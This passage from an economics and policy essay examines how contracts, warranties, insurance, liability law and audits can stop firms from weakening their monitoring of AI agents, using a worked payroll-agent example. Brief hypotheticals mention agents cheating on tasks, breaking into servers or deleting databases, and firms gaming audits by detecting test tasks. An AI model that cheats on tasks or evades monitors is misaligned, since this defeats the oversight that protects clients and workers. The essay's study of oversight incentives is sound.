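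A good score could even give a firm an excuse to cut its checks. If B switched to A's model and dropped its checks, it could advertise the model with the best score on the list while twice as many tasks on which the agent had cheated reached its clients.

Testing deployers' checks is harder than testing models. Gray Swan can test most models without the developer's help, because anyone can download them or pay to use them. To measure the payroll company's monitor, an outsider would have to plant mistakes in the company's system and count how many the monitor missed. The company would have to agree, and if its monitor is weak, it has little reason to do so unless a client, insurer or regulator insists.

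## Contracts and insurance that make checking pay

A client that wants the payroll company to keep checking its agent can demand a contract that lets the client test the checks or makes the company pay when a mistake gets through. Manufacturers have long used both kinds of terms with their suppliers, and economists have worked out what a buyer must be able to observe for each to work.

### What the buyer has to observe

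A supplier that expects the buyer to inspect its parts may take less care in making them. In *Information, Contracting, and Quality Costs*, Baiman, Fischer and Rajan (2000) model a supplier that spends money to avoid selling defective products and a buyer that spends money to find them. Each is tempted to spend too little and leave the problem to the other. A contract can remove the temptation for both if it depends on the right facts and a court can verify them. Any row of this table gives a sufficient set of facts.

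| What the contract depends on | Equivalent for the payroll company and its client |
|---|---|
| The supplier's prevention | How carefully the company set up and checked its agent |
| The buyer's inspection, plus either the defects it catches or those it misses | How many records the client re-checks, plus the mistakes found before or after payday |
| Both the defects the buyer catches and those it misses | Mistakes found before payday and mistakes found after it |

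The company's own monitor counts as prevention here, because it stops mistakes from reaching the client. The arrangement in the last row looks the most practical for agents, since nobody has to observe anyone's effort. The two sides only have to agree on what counts as a mistake and keep a record of each one.

Contracts work better when both sides can agree on what counts as a mistake. Baiman and colleagues find that if a contract can depend on whether the buyer returned a product but not on whether the product failed inspection, the supplier spends less on prevention, the buyer spends more on inspection, and the total cost of quality is higher. Making the inspection result verifiable improves the product. A client that rejects a correction should therefore be able to point to a test that both sides accepted in advance.

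A buyer can also pay a supplier well enough that inspection is unnecessary. *Competition or Compensation* (Taylor and Wiggins, 1997) contrasts an "American" system, with competitive bidding, large orders and inspections, with a "Japanese" system, in which the buyer keeps returning to a supplier that earns a premium, places small orders and does not inspect. Which is better depends on the cost of setting up an order relative to the cost of inspecting it. Setting up an agent for another batch of work costs little and inspecting its work costs a lot, which favours the Japanese system. But a price war destroys the premium that system depends on, so a client that takes the lowest bid every year should expect to inspect the work itself.

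### A warranty in the payroll example

After the price war in the earlier example, the payroll company's check cost $0.30 a task and was worth $0.28. Each mistake that got through cost the company $150 and its client another $150, and clients discovered half of these mistakes. Suppose the company now promises to reimburse clients for the mistakes they discover.

| Warranty | Company's average direct loss per mistake | Worth of the check after the price war | Worth with no future profit to protect |
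|---|---|---|---|
| None | $150 | $0.28 | $0.21 |
| 20% of the client's loss | $165 | Just over $0.30 | $0.23 |
| All of the client's loss | $225 | $0.39 | $0.32 |

The 20% warranty raises the share the company bears from 50% to 55%, which is barely enough for it to keep the check. The full warranty raises that share to 75%, and the company then keeps the check even if it expects no future business from the client.

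The company needs to charge more to offer this, because paying for both the check and the full warranty leaves it 6.5 cents a task worse off than dropping the check and promising nothing. Its clients are 25.5 cents a task better off, so any price rise between those two figures benefits both sides. A price war need not prevent such a deal, as long as clients compare the price plus their expected losses rather than the price alone.

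A warranty also gives the company a reason to keep quiet about mistakes that clients haven't noticed. If clients discovered only a quarter of the mistakes, the full warranty would raise the share of losses the company bears to 62.5%. The warranty may also make clients careless, since they lose less when they miss a mistake, and it is worthless if the company has no money to pay claims.

### Holding back payment

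A client can avoid having to recover money from the company by holding back part of the payment. Babich and Tang (2012), in *Managing Opportunistic Supplier Product Adulteration*, studied buyers whose suppliers might secretly adulterate their products. The buyer could either inspect the product and pay immediately if it passed, or defer payment and pay only if its customers had not discovered a problem. Inspection could not completely deter cheating, but deferred payment could. Combining the two was no better than using whichever suited the situation.

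Suppose a client buys 1,000 corrections a month for $3,000, holds back part of the payment for a month, and keeps that part if a mistake comes to light. The chance that one does is about 26% if the company runs its check and 63% if it doesn't. After the price war, the company saves $20 per 1,000 tasks by dropping the check, so holding back a little over $54 would make checking more profitable than skipping it. If the company faced no damages and had no future profit to lose, the client would have to hold back about $804, or 27% of the bill.

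A careful company would still lose the money in about a quarter of months and would raise its price to compensate. Waiting to be paid also costs it money. If it borrows at 1% a month, a one-month delay on $804 costs about $8, and waiting two years for a tax audit would cost about $217 on every monthly bill. Deferred payment therefore works much better for mistakes that surface quickly, such as missing overtime, than for a misread tax rule.

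In Babich and Tang's model, the choice between inspection and deferred payment depends on how accurate inspection is for its cost, how much the buyer owes when a bad product gets through, how much the supplier saves by cheating, and how the two firms' borrowing costs compare with the speed at which customers find defects. They conclude that deferred payment is preferable when the temptation to cheat or the consequences are small. A client might reasonably defer payment for routine corrections but insist on checking every change to the bank account that receives someone's salary.

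### Sharing the cost of a recall

Someone has to decide who pays when a product made by two firms fails. *Quality Improvement Incentives and Product Recall Cost Sharing Contracts* (Chao, Iravani and Savaskan, 2009) examines a manufacturer that makes one component of a product and buys the other. Either component can cause a recall, and neither firm can see the other's effort to prevent one. The manufacturer resembles a deployer that builds a payroll service around a developer's model.

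An earlier version, *External Quality Cost Sharing Contracts in Supply Chains* (Chao, 2007), works through the possible contracts. If the manufacturer pays for every recall, the supplier makes no effort. The manufacturer also makes too little effort, because perfecting its own component achieves less when the supplier's is likely to fail anyway. If the firms split the cost of every recall at a fixed rate, both make too little effort, since each bears only part of the loss.

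Charging whichever firm was at fault sounds like the obvious remedy, but it makes both firms spend too much. Each firm gains from preventing recalls and gains again because, if a recall happens anyway, the blame is more likely to fall on the other. The solution is to investigate only recalls that happen before a certain time, charge the firm at fault for those, and split later ones at a fixed rate. If investigations cost nothing, the cut-off as a share of the contract's length is

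−ln(1 − Λe^(−Λ)) / Λ

Here Λ is the combined failure rate over the contract when both firms make the right effort. If Λ is 0.5, which means a 39% chance of a recall, the firms should investigate recalls during the first 72% of the contract. If Λ is 0.1, they should investigate them during the first 95%.

The contract works only if an investigation can identify the component at fault. Chao assumes it always can. If an agent gets an overtime payment wrong, the model might have misread a rule, or the payroll company might have given it an outdated one. The records needed to tell which may belong to several companies. A contract that shares losses by fault must therefore require both firms to keep their logs and hand them over.

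The firm at fault may also be unable to pay. Chao describes how Volkswagen recalled about 500,000 cars in 2003 to replace faulty ignition coils made by Bremi. The recall cost $83 million, about twice Bremi's annual revenue. In the model, a manufacturer can charge such a supplier only part of the cost when the supplier is at fault and still get the right effort from both firms.

### What developers promise their customers

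The supplier of an AI agent is often richer than the customer, but its standard contract leaves most of the loss with the customer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide the service "as is", with no warranty that its outputs are accurate, and make customers responsible for deciding where human review is appropriate. They exclude lost profits and lost data from damages and cap the rest at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, even if Anthropic was negligent.

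Suppose the payroll company runs 10,000 tasks a month and pays Anthropic $1.50 for each. Its annual fees would be $180,000, which would also be the cap. If one task in 1,000 caused a $300 loss, a year's losses would come to $36,000, well below the cap. The missing warranty would then matter more than the cap, because the company would have little basis for claiming anything. The cap would matter in a disaster such as a $2 million failure, where the company could recover at most 9% of its loss.

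OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 offers customers slightly more. OpenAI warrants that its services will broadly match their documentation, and its liability cap, also 12 months' payments, does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But customers must protect OpenAI against claims arising from their own applications. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make customers responsible for what its agents do on their behalf and for "oversight appropriate to the task", including reviewing the agents' actions.

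Large customers may negotiate better terms, but these standard ones give other deployers a strong reason to check their agents' work. They give the developer much less reason to maintain the classifiers and monitors that only it can run, though concern for its reputation is a separate reason to do so.

Some responsibilities would stay with the deployer even under a generous contract. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) argues that a company can safely hand a task to an outside agent when the result is cheap to verify and the supplier can take responsibility for it. Otherwise, the company needs to control the evidence, review and sign-off itself. The payroll company could buy software that reads timesheets but would probably have to keep final approval of tax filings. The paper offers a theory with illustrations and does not measure what companies do.

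Developers do take on one kind of loss, from copyright claims, but only for customers who use certain checks. Microsoft (2024) promised to defend commercial customers against copyright claims over the output of its AI services and pay any resulting judgments, provided they used its guardrails and content filters. For code generation, Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* include turning on a detector for protected code and a filter that blocks jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The licensing consultancy SAMexpert reports that Microsoft last updated this list in March 2026 and that the protection still applies. OpenAI also withdraws its copyright protection from customers who disable, ignore or don't use relevant safety features.

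A customer that switches off the filter to save money would therefore lose something valuable. Developers could extend the arrangement to agents by covering part of the loss from a harmful action if the deployer had kept a specified monitor running. But this condition mainly protects checks that are either on or off. A deployer could keep the monitor running and stop reading its alerts unless the contract also required a response to them.

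### Paying for each outcome

Some sellers charge only when their agent succeeds. Intercom charges $0.99 each time Fin, its customer-service agent, resolves a customer's issue, and nothing if the customer asks for a person (*Fin pricing*). This gives Intercom a reason to prevent failures that customers complain about, whereas a seller that charges per token also earns money from failed attempts.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as success. Intercom counts an issue as resolved if the customer confirms it or stays silent for 24 hours after Fin's last answer. It therefore bills for a frustrated customer who leaves without replying, though it cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help.

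Suppose an agent sold on these terms handles 1,000 conversations. It solves 600 customers' problems, another 300 customers ask for a person, and 100 leave with a wrong answer and never return. The seller bills for 700 conversations, including the 100 that ended in a wrong answer. If the seller added a verifier pass that caught 70 of the wrong answers and sent those customers to a person, it would lose about $69 in fees and also pay for the check. Payment per outcome would then reward the seller for not checking, because its fees would depend on what Pinter calls a proxy score.

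A buyer can fix this by judging some outcomes itself. If it reviewed a random tenth of the billed conversations, refused to pay for the wrong answers it found and charged a penalty of more than $8.91 for each, the seller would lose money on wrong answers on average. The penalty has to rise if the buyer reviews fewer conversations. *Penalties, rewards, and inspection* (2001), a paper on supply contracts, shows more generally that the penalty or reward needed to get the quality a buyer wants depends on how the buyer inspects.

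Guarantees can have the same weakness. Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) lets new customers who are unhappy within 90 days, for any reason, recover what they spent on Fin, up to $1 million, but it does not cover the harm from a wrong answer. Intercom's *What is the Fin Guarantee?* makes a bolder offer to customers with more than 250,000 conversations a month, promising them $1 million if Fin resolves less than 65% of those conversations. For a customer of that size, this equals about six months of fees at the 65% rate, so Intercom has a lot to lose. But if Intercom counts resolutions as it does for billing, conversations in which people give up without saying so count toward the target. Fini, a rival, also included customer satisfaction in its guarantee, which makes the guarantee harder to meet with wrong answers.

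### The right to test a check

A client could instead write the monitor's detection rate into the contract and test it. Suppose the payroll company promises that its monitor catches 70% of harmful mistakes. The client plants 50 realistic mistakes at unannounced times and treats fewer than 30 catches as a breach. A monitor that catches 70% would fail this test about 5% of the time, while one that had slipped to 40% would pass less than 1% of the time. If the company couldn't recognise the planted mistakes, the client would discover such a drop in days, whereas discovering it from ordinary work could take 13,000 tasks.

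Current audit terms give customers much less. OpenAI's agreement lets a customer request a copy of OpenAI's latest independent security audit once a year. That audit covers OpenAI's security policies and controls, and the agreement gives the customer no right to test how many bad actions a monitor catches. If OpenAI materially weakens its security measures as a whole, the customer may leave but must give notice within five business days of the change. A customer that first learns of the change from the next annual audit would miss that deadline.

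The right to leave a contract is more useful when switching is easy, as Burnat and Davidson's model of switching costs implied. Anthropic's customers can end their contract at any time by giving notice. OpenAI's customers may have promised to spend a minimum amount, which they still owe if they leave without cause. Under either contract, a deployer that leaves has the larger burden of rebuilding its prompts and software around another model. It can reduce that work by keeping its test cases and logs in a form that works with a rival's model.

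Testing a supplier may also lead a client to do less checking of its own. *Are Supply and Plant Inspections Complements or Substitutes?*, a study of biotechnology purchasing, concludes that inspecting a supplier's plant replaces inspecting its deliveries when the buyer cannot commit to how thoroughly it will inspect them. If the payroll company's monitor passed its test, the client might stop re-checking records. That would be sensible only if the monitor caught the mistakes the client's own staff had been finding.

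### How insurance can help or harm

An insurer can back a warranty that a small company might be unable to honour. But insurance can also weaken the company's reason to check. If a policy covered the payroll company's whole $150 direct loss from each mistake, the check would be worth only $0.07 a task to the company after the price war, because it would protect only future business.

The insurer could require the check as a condition of cover. Without a warranty, the check would save the insurer only $0.21 in claims per task, less than the $0.30 it costs. If the company had given its clients the full warranty and insured that too, the check would save the insurer nearly $0.32 per task, so the insurer could require it and still lower the premium enough to leave the company better off. Insurance therefore works best when a contract or law already makes the company bear its clients' losses.

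An insurer with thousands of customers would also see enough irreversible failures to estimate what they cost, which a small deployer can't do from its own records.

The best-known insurer to work this way is Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in Connecticut in 1866, when boiler explosions were a common cause of death in factories and on steamboats. It sent inspectors to look for faults such as corroded plates and defective safety valves, and owners had to deal with any faults found to get cover. Boiler insurers traditionally spent more on inspections than on claims. Inspections can be worth the money even when they cost more than the remaining claims. In the payroll example with a full warranty, the check pays for itself even though it costs $0.30 a task and the remaining claims cost less than $0.14.

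This arrangement suits boilers because they wear out slowly, so an inspector can learn something about the months ahead from one visit. An insurer that inspected a deployer's monitor once a year would learn little about how well the monitor worked after the developer next updated the model, so the insurer would need frequent tests or continuous access to records.

Some insurers are avoiding the risk instead. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. Others are offering to cover the risk. In 2025, Armilla began offering AI liability cover backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a standard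 for AI agents that includes outside testing. The company links the standard to insurance.

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that people expect too much of insurers as a substitute for regulation, because insurers often lack the incentive or the ability to reduce risk. An insurer can profit from covering a dangerous activity if it charges enough, or avoid losses by excluding the activity from coverage. Insurers also compete on price, so one that requires expensive monitoring may lose the payroll company to another that requires only a questionnaire. Cost competition would then erode monitoring through the insurance market instead of the AI market.

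Cyber insurance supports much of this criticism. Insurers relied heavily on questionnaires until ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020. They then raised prices and limited cover, but the losses also led many to require multifactor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity.

Enforcing the requirement was harder. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services, alleging that the company had overstated its use of multifactor authentication. Travelers investigated after a ransomware attack, too late to prevent it. An insurer that asks deployers whether they monitor their agents could likewise discover a false answer only after an incident.

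Even an exclusion can encourage checking. If the payroll company lost its cover, it would bear the $150 direct loss again, and the check would be worth $0.28 a task to the company instead of $0.07. But a reseller with few assets could go bankrupt after a large failure and leave its clients with the loss.

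## Liability rules that put the cost of failures on the firm

A contract protects only the people who sign it. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's hacking tests, and workers whose wages the payroll company's agent gets wrong have no contract with it. Liability law can make a firm pay people it harms even without a contract, which is why Catalini and colleagues want rules that charge firms for the rare disasters their agents cause. Whether such a rule keeps firms from dropping checks on their agents depends largely on what the victim has to prove.

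### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, which raises the share of failure costs it bears. Under negligence, it pays only if it fell short of the level of care the law expects (the standard of care), so the rule gives it a reason to keep a monitor only if courts think a careful firm would have run one.

After the price war, the payroll company's check cost $0.30 a task and was worth $0.28 to the company. Suppose the law now makes the company liable for its clients' losses, and clients notice half of the mistakes and claim for those.

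| Rule | Worth of the check per task |
|---|---|
| No liability to clients | $0.28 |
| Strict liability | $0.39 |
| Negligence, and courts expect monitoring | $0.39–0.43 |
| Negligence, and courts do not expect monitoring | $0.28 |

Negligence can give the stronger incentive because a company that meets the standard owes nothing even for the mistakes its check misses. The lower figure in that row applies if clients can recover only for mistakes the missing check would have caught, and the higher figure applies if they can recover for every mistake they notice. In the last row, a company that is careful in other ways owes its clients nothing even without the check, so it drops the check.

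American judges have a test for negligence that is much like Deming's rule. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The payroll company drops its check only because it counts just its own share of the losses. The check costs $0.30 per task and prevents $0.42 of direct losses to everyone affected, including the company, so skipping it would fail Hand's test.

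Courts also look at what other firms do, which is a problem if a price war has led the whole industry to drop a check. Hand dealt with that problem in a 1932 case about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm. A radio forecast would have warned the crews, and although few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, the court held the owner liable. A court could likewise hold a firm liable for not using monitors, though it would first have to be convinced that they work and are affordable.

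Negligence rules are weaker against erosion that outsiders can't see. A court can easily establish that a company had no monitor, but it would have much more trouble establishing that the company had switched to a cheaper one that caught 40% of mistakes instead of 70%, and then deciding which of the two a careful firm would have used. Under strict liability, the company pays for the extra failures without anyone having to measure the monitor, though someone still has to trace the harm to the company. Similarly, in Burnat and Davidson's model of proxy compliance, liability tied to outcomes makes the developer do more to prevent harm even when the evidence about its system is poor.

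### Whether competition can replace liability

Liability law might do little to improve safety if customers already leave unsafe firms. Chen and Hua (2017), in *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, examine this possibility in a model where firms sell differentiated products and care about their reputations. In the model, customers may take less care if firms must compensate them fully for harm. Partial liability combined with concern for reputation can be enough to make firms invest in safety.

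The effect of competition on the best level of liability depends on the source of the competition. When products become more alike, prices fall and a good reputation earns less, so the best level of liability rises. Adding competitors also makes reputation less valuable, but it can either raise or lower what a firm gains by cutting safety. The best level of liability may therefore rise over one range and fall over another as the number of competitors grows. The working version, *Competition, product safety, and product liability* (Chen and Hua, 2015), differs from the published one in describing the gain from cutting safety as simply shrinking.

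In the payroll example, the company would keep its $0.30 check before the price war as long as it bore at least 38% of the direct losses. The price war halves the future profit at stake, which raises that minimum to 55%. But if competition had also reduced the company's saving from dropping the check from $0.30 to $0.20, the minimum would be only 31%, lower than before the price war. A legislator who knew only that the number of sellers had doubled therefore could not tell whether the law should become stricter.

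Daughety and Reinganum (2005), in *Markets, Torts and Social Inefficiency*, find that competition can produce too much safety. They study safety that is a fixed cost, such as a better design, rather than a cost of each unit sold. Firms spend too little on it when their products are poor substitutes and too much when they are close substitutes. They overspend because each firm gains from taking customers from its rivals, but society does not. The more firms there are in the industry, the less similar the products have to be for firms to overspend.

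The distinction matters for agents because training a model is mostly a fixed cost and monitoring is mostly a cost per task. Competition between developers of similar models could push them to spend heavily on better training while deployers spend less on monitoring. That would be harmless if the better training prevented at least as many failures as the monitors had caught, but Boeing's figures showed that this condition is hard to meet.

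Firms sometimes accept liability voluntarily, and Hua and Spier (2020) explain in *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* why many don't. In their model, some customers get more value from a product but also have more accidents with it. If these heavy users still benefit more than light users, even after accident losses, the firm disclaims liability and invests too little in safety.

Suppose a developer charges two customers the same price. The light user values the agent at $120 a month and expects $10 of losses from failures, while the heavy user values it at $200 and expects $60. If the developer disclaims liability, it can charge each of them $110 and collect $220. If it accepts liability, it can charge each $120 but pays out $70, which leaves $170, so it prefers to disclaim. Suppose also that a $20 monitor would halve the losses. The monitor would save the customers $35, but the developer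 could raise its price by only the $5 that the light user saves. It would collect $10 more, which is less than the monitor costs, so it doesn't buy the monitor. Heavy users of agents probably gain more and suffer more failures, so this may partly explain why developers' standard terms leave most losses with the customer.

Liability has its own costs, including lawyers and court time. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) doubt that it is worth the expense for many widely sold products, given the safety that market forces and regulation already provide. Their argument is weaker for monitoring, because customers rarely see how well a monitor works and so can't reward firms for good ones.

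### Firms that cannot pay and harms nobody traces

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works well when firms know more about their risks than a regulator does, and badly when firms can't pay for the harm they cause or are unlikely to be sued.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) deals with firms that can't pay for all the harm they cause. A firm with $100,000 treats a $2 million disaster as a $100,000 one, because it cannot lose more than it has. Shavell found that this problem is somewhat less severe under negligence than under strict liability.

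Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 million loss to strangers. A $10,000 monitor would cut that chance to 0.3%, preventing $14,000 of expected losses, so it is worth buying. Under strict liability, the monitor reduces the firm's chance of losing everything by 0.7 percentage points, so a firm will buy it only if it has at least about $1.4 million in assets. Under negligence, a firm that buys the monitor avoids liability altogether, which removes the full 1% chance, so $1 million in assets is enough. A small reseller with $50,000 in assets skips the monitor under either rule.

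Victims may also never sue, because each loses only a little, they cannot tell who caused the harm, or years have passed. If an agent leaves a security hole that costs another company $100,000, and victims trace only one such hole in 20 to the agent, the deployer's expected bill is $5,000. Courts could in principle award 20 times the damages in the cases victims do trace. But an award of $2 million would bankrupt many deployers, which brings back the first problem.

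Delay weakens liability even for a rich firm that expects to pay. At an interest rate of 10%, a $100,000 bill due in five years costs the firm about $62,000 today. The manager who cut the monitor may pay nothing if they collect a bonus for the savings this year and change jobs next year. The firm can reduce this problem by holding back part of the bonus.

Some proposals try to close these gaps. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has published a model bill for American states that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would have six years to sue from when they discover an injury, rather than from when the failure occurs. Contracts that force others to cover a developer's liability would be void. A separate model bill from the institute, on product liability, would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable,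 so a victim of a reseller that cannot pay could collect from the developer.

### When monitoring logs become evidence

Monitoring creates a record of what went wrong, and a victim's lawyer can ask for it. A firm might regret having a record like OpenAI's June alert before the Hugging Face attack, because without a monitor it could have argued that it had no warning.

How much this discourages monitoring depends on how well the monitor works. Suppose the payroll company is strictly liable, and its logs raise the share of clients' losses it has to pay from 50% to 80%. Its check catches 70% of mistakes, so the check is still worth $0.36 a task, compared with $0.39 if the logs didn't raise that share. But if the check caught less than about 14% of mistakes, the company would be better off without it, even if the check were free. A firm might also keep a good monitor but delete its logs after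 a week. The firm would still stop the mistakes the monitor catches, but would be less likely to find out later which ones it missed.

Logs can also help the firm defend itself. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure. The argument is most plausible under negligence, where a log showing that staff answered every alert within minutes is good evidence of care. Under strict liability, proof of care is not a defence, though a log might still show that someone else caused the harm.

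Lawmakers have several ways to keep firms from avoiding record-keeping. US federal courts already refuse to accept a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, so a deployer can strengthen its monitor after a failure without admitting fault. American hospitals can send analyses of their errors to patient-safety organisations, and a 2005 federal law generally keeps those analyses out of lawsuits while leaving the original medical records available. The same division would suit AI agents, because a firm could investigate its failures candidly and victims could still get the log of what the agent did.

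A liability shield that is too broad would reward developers for publishing documents rather than for monitoring well. *SB3444* (2026), a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would shield a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that published both could negligently run a poor monitor and still be shielded.

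### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product, including software accessed through the cloud, so it can apply to an AI agent. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Its 1985 predecessor still governs older products.

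Liability under the directive is strict, so the victim does not have to prove negligence, but must prove that the product was defective (less safe than people are entitled to expect) and that the defect caused the damage. A firm can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. It generally can't escape liability by arguing that a later update it controlled introduced the defect, which is important for agents because their developers may change the model every month.

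The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. A victim with a plausible case can ask a court to order the firm to disclose evidence, and if the firm refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The firm can try to rebut the presumption. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim has shown that it is likely.

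These provisions discourage firms from hiding logs more than from never keeping them, because a court can only order a firm to disclose evidence it has. A separate duty to keep logs would close that gap.

The directive's largest limit is the kind of loss it covers. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. It also excludes purely financial losses, so a worker underpaid by the payroll agent would have no claim under it. The European Commission had proposed a companion law to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but announced in 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal.

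### California and Congress

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, is much narrower. It bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 creates no new right to sue, so the victim still needs a claim under other law, such as negligence. The defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that it was unforeseeable or blame another party. The problem with logs arises again here, because a deployer whose monitor had flagged similar behaviour will struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. AB 316 therefore raises the share of losses that a firm bears mainly in cases it might otherwise have won by blaming its agent.

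The most ambitious proposal in Congress is the SAFE AI Act, which would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors published an outline in November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and released the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. States could keep stronger laws.

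Another draft, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, addresses agents directly. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Both drafts target the developer, which suits failures that begin in the model. But a deployer that switched off its own monitor might then expect the developer to pay for any resulting harm.

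Other drafts are closer to a negligence standard. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators were negotiating a draft in September that would have given AI firms a duty of care and overridden state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft from March would impose such a duty on deployers as well as developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. A duty of care would protect monitoring only if courts or regulators decided that it included monitoring.

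### Which failures the rules reach

| Failure | EU directive | AB 316 | Draft SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent controlling a home device injures someone | Yes, if the product was defective | Removes one defence | Probably, if the action was unintended |
| Agent breaks into another company's servers | No, because companies can't claim | Removes one defence | Yes, this is the clearest case |
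| Agent deletes the deployer's own database | No, because the data is professional | Removes one defence, but contract limits may still apply | Probably not, because the deployer is a customer |
| Agent underpays a client's staff | No, because the loss is purely financial | Helps only if the worker has another claim | Unclear |

In the last case, underpaid workers would normally claim their wages from their employer, which is the payroll company's client. The client could try to recover the money from the payroll company, and the payroll company from the developer, but each claim would depend mainly on the contract between the two companies. If the developer's standard terms exclude the payroll company's claim, the payroll company bears the loss.

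## Rules that require monitoring and audits that test it

A victim can collect damages only after the harm, and only by tracing it to a firm that can pay. A regulator can instead require every firm to run checks beforehand. If a rule makes the payroll company and its rivals all run the $0.30 check, none of them can undercut the others by skipping it. In the earlier game between two rivals, each gained 0.5 by cutting safety, whatever the other did. An expected penalty of more than 0.5 would lead both to maintain safety, and each would receive a payoff of 4 instead of 2.

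The penalty has to exceed what a firm saves by skipping checks between inspections. Suppose a reseller runs 10,000 tasks a month, bears none of the losses its agent causes, and saves $3,000 a month by skipping the check. If an inspector visits once every two years on average, the fine has to exceed $72,000. The payroll company bears part of its losses and gains only $200 a month by skipping, so a fine just over $4,800 would be enough. A reseller with $50,000 in assets can't pay $72,000, but annual visits would reduce the necessary fine to about $36,000, which it could pay.

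A minimum monitoring requirement can also be set too high. If an agent makes two mistakes per 1,000 tasks, a check that costs $0.30 per task prevents $0.42 of direct losses per task, so requiring it makes people better off overall. If the agent makes one mistake per 2,000 tasks, the same check prevents only about $0.10 of losses per task. A sensible rule would therefore depend on the risk of the task.

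### Four ways to write the rule

If a rule requires only that a company have a monitor, the company can comply with the cheapest one. In the earlier example of tiered monitoring, the payroll company could spend 1.5 cents a task and catch 54% of mistakes with a high detector threshold, or spend 5 cents and catch 81% with a medium one. Both settings would meet the rule. Regulators have at least four designs to choose from.

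| Design | What the payroll company must do | Erosion it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Required process | Run a monitor, name a reviewer, keep logs | A weaker monitor, a higher threshold, unread alerts |
| Required detection rate | Stop a set share of planted mistakes | Failures unlike the planted ones |
| Incident reporting | Tell the regulator about serious failures | Failures that nobody notices |
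| Independent inspection | Let an outsider examine and test its checks | Changes between visits, or a lenient inspector |

A required process is the easiest to enforce, since an inspector can confirm from documents that a monitor exists.

Requiring a minimum detection rate gets closer to what the regulator wants, but the test needs enough planted mistakes. Suppose the rule requires 70% and the regulator uses the earlier contract test, with 50 planted mistakes and a pass mark of 30. A monitor that catches 54% of mistakes would pass about a quarter of the time. With 200 planted mistakes and a pass mark of 130, it would pass about once in 1,000 tests. The test also has to count the mistakes stopped, not just those flagged, because a company could otherwise pass by flagging almost everything and ignoring the flags.

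Companies can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. A deployer could similarly send suspected test tasks to a better monitor, so auditors have to plant mistakes unannounced and make them look like ordinary work.

Incident reporting costs little, but it can make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Suppose two companies' agents each make 20 mistakes. The first company stops 16 and discovers three of the four that get through. The second stops ten and discovers only two of the other ten. The first therefore reports three incidents and the second reports two. Under-reporting can be large. After the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, fined a few large plants for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more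 than doubled. A regulator therefore needs a second source, such as complaints from clients, to find out who is under-reporting.

In Burnat and Davidson's model, a reporting rule is only as strong as the share of incidents that reach the regulator in usable form. In their worked example with high switching costs, expected harm is 0.37 without a reporting rule. If one incident in five reached the regulator and carried the same penalty as other evidence of harm, their equations give 0.19. If 42% did, the developer would eliminate the harm. These illustrative figures suggest that even incomplete reporting can be useful if penalties follow.

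An independent inspector can combine the other three designs by reading the logs, planting mistakes and looking for incidents the company didn't report. Burnat and Davidson warn that audits can become ceremonial when the auditor and the client both benefit from appearing rigorous. New York's garages had that problem, and an experiment in India tested a way to fix it.

### Changing who pays the auditor

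Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant originally chose and paid its own auditor. The scheme had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could ban auditors who filed false reports.

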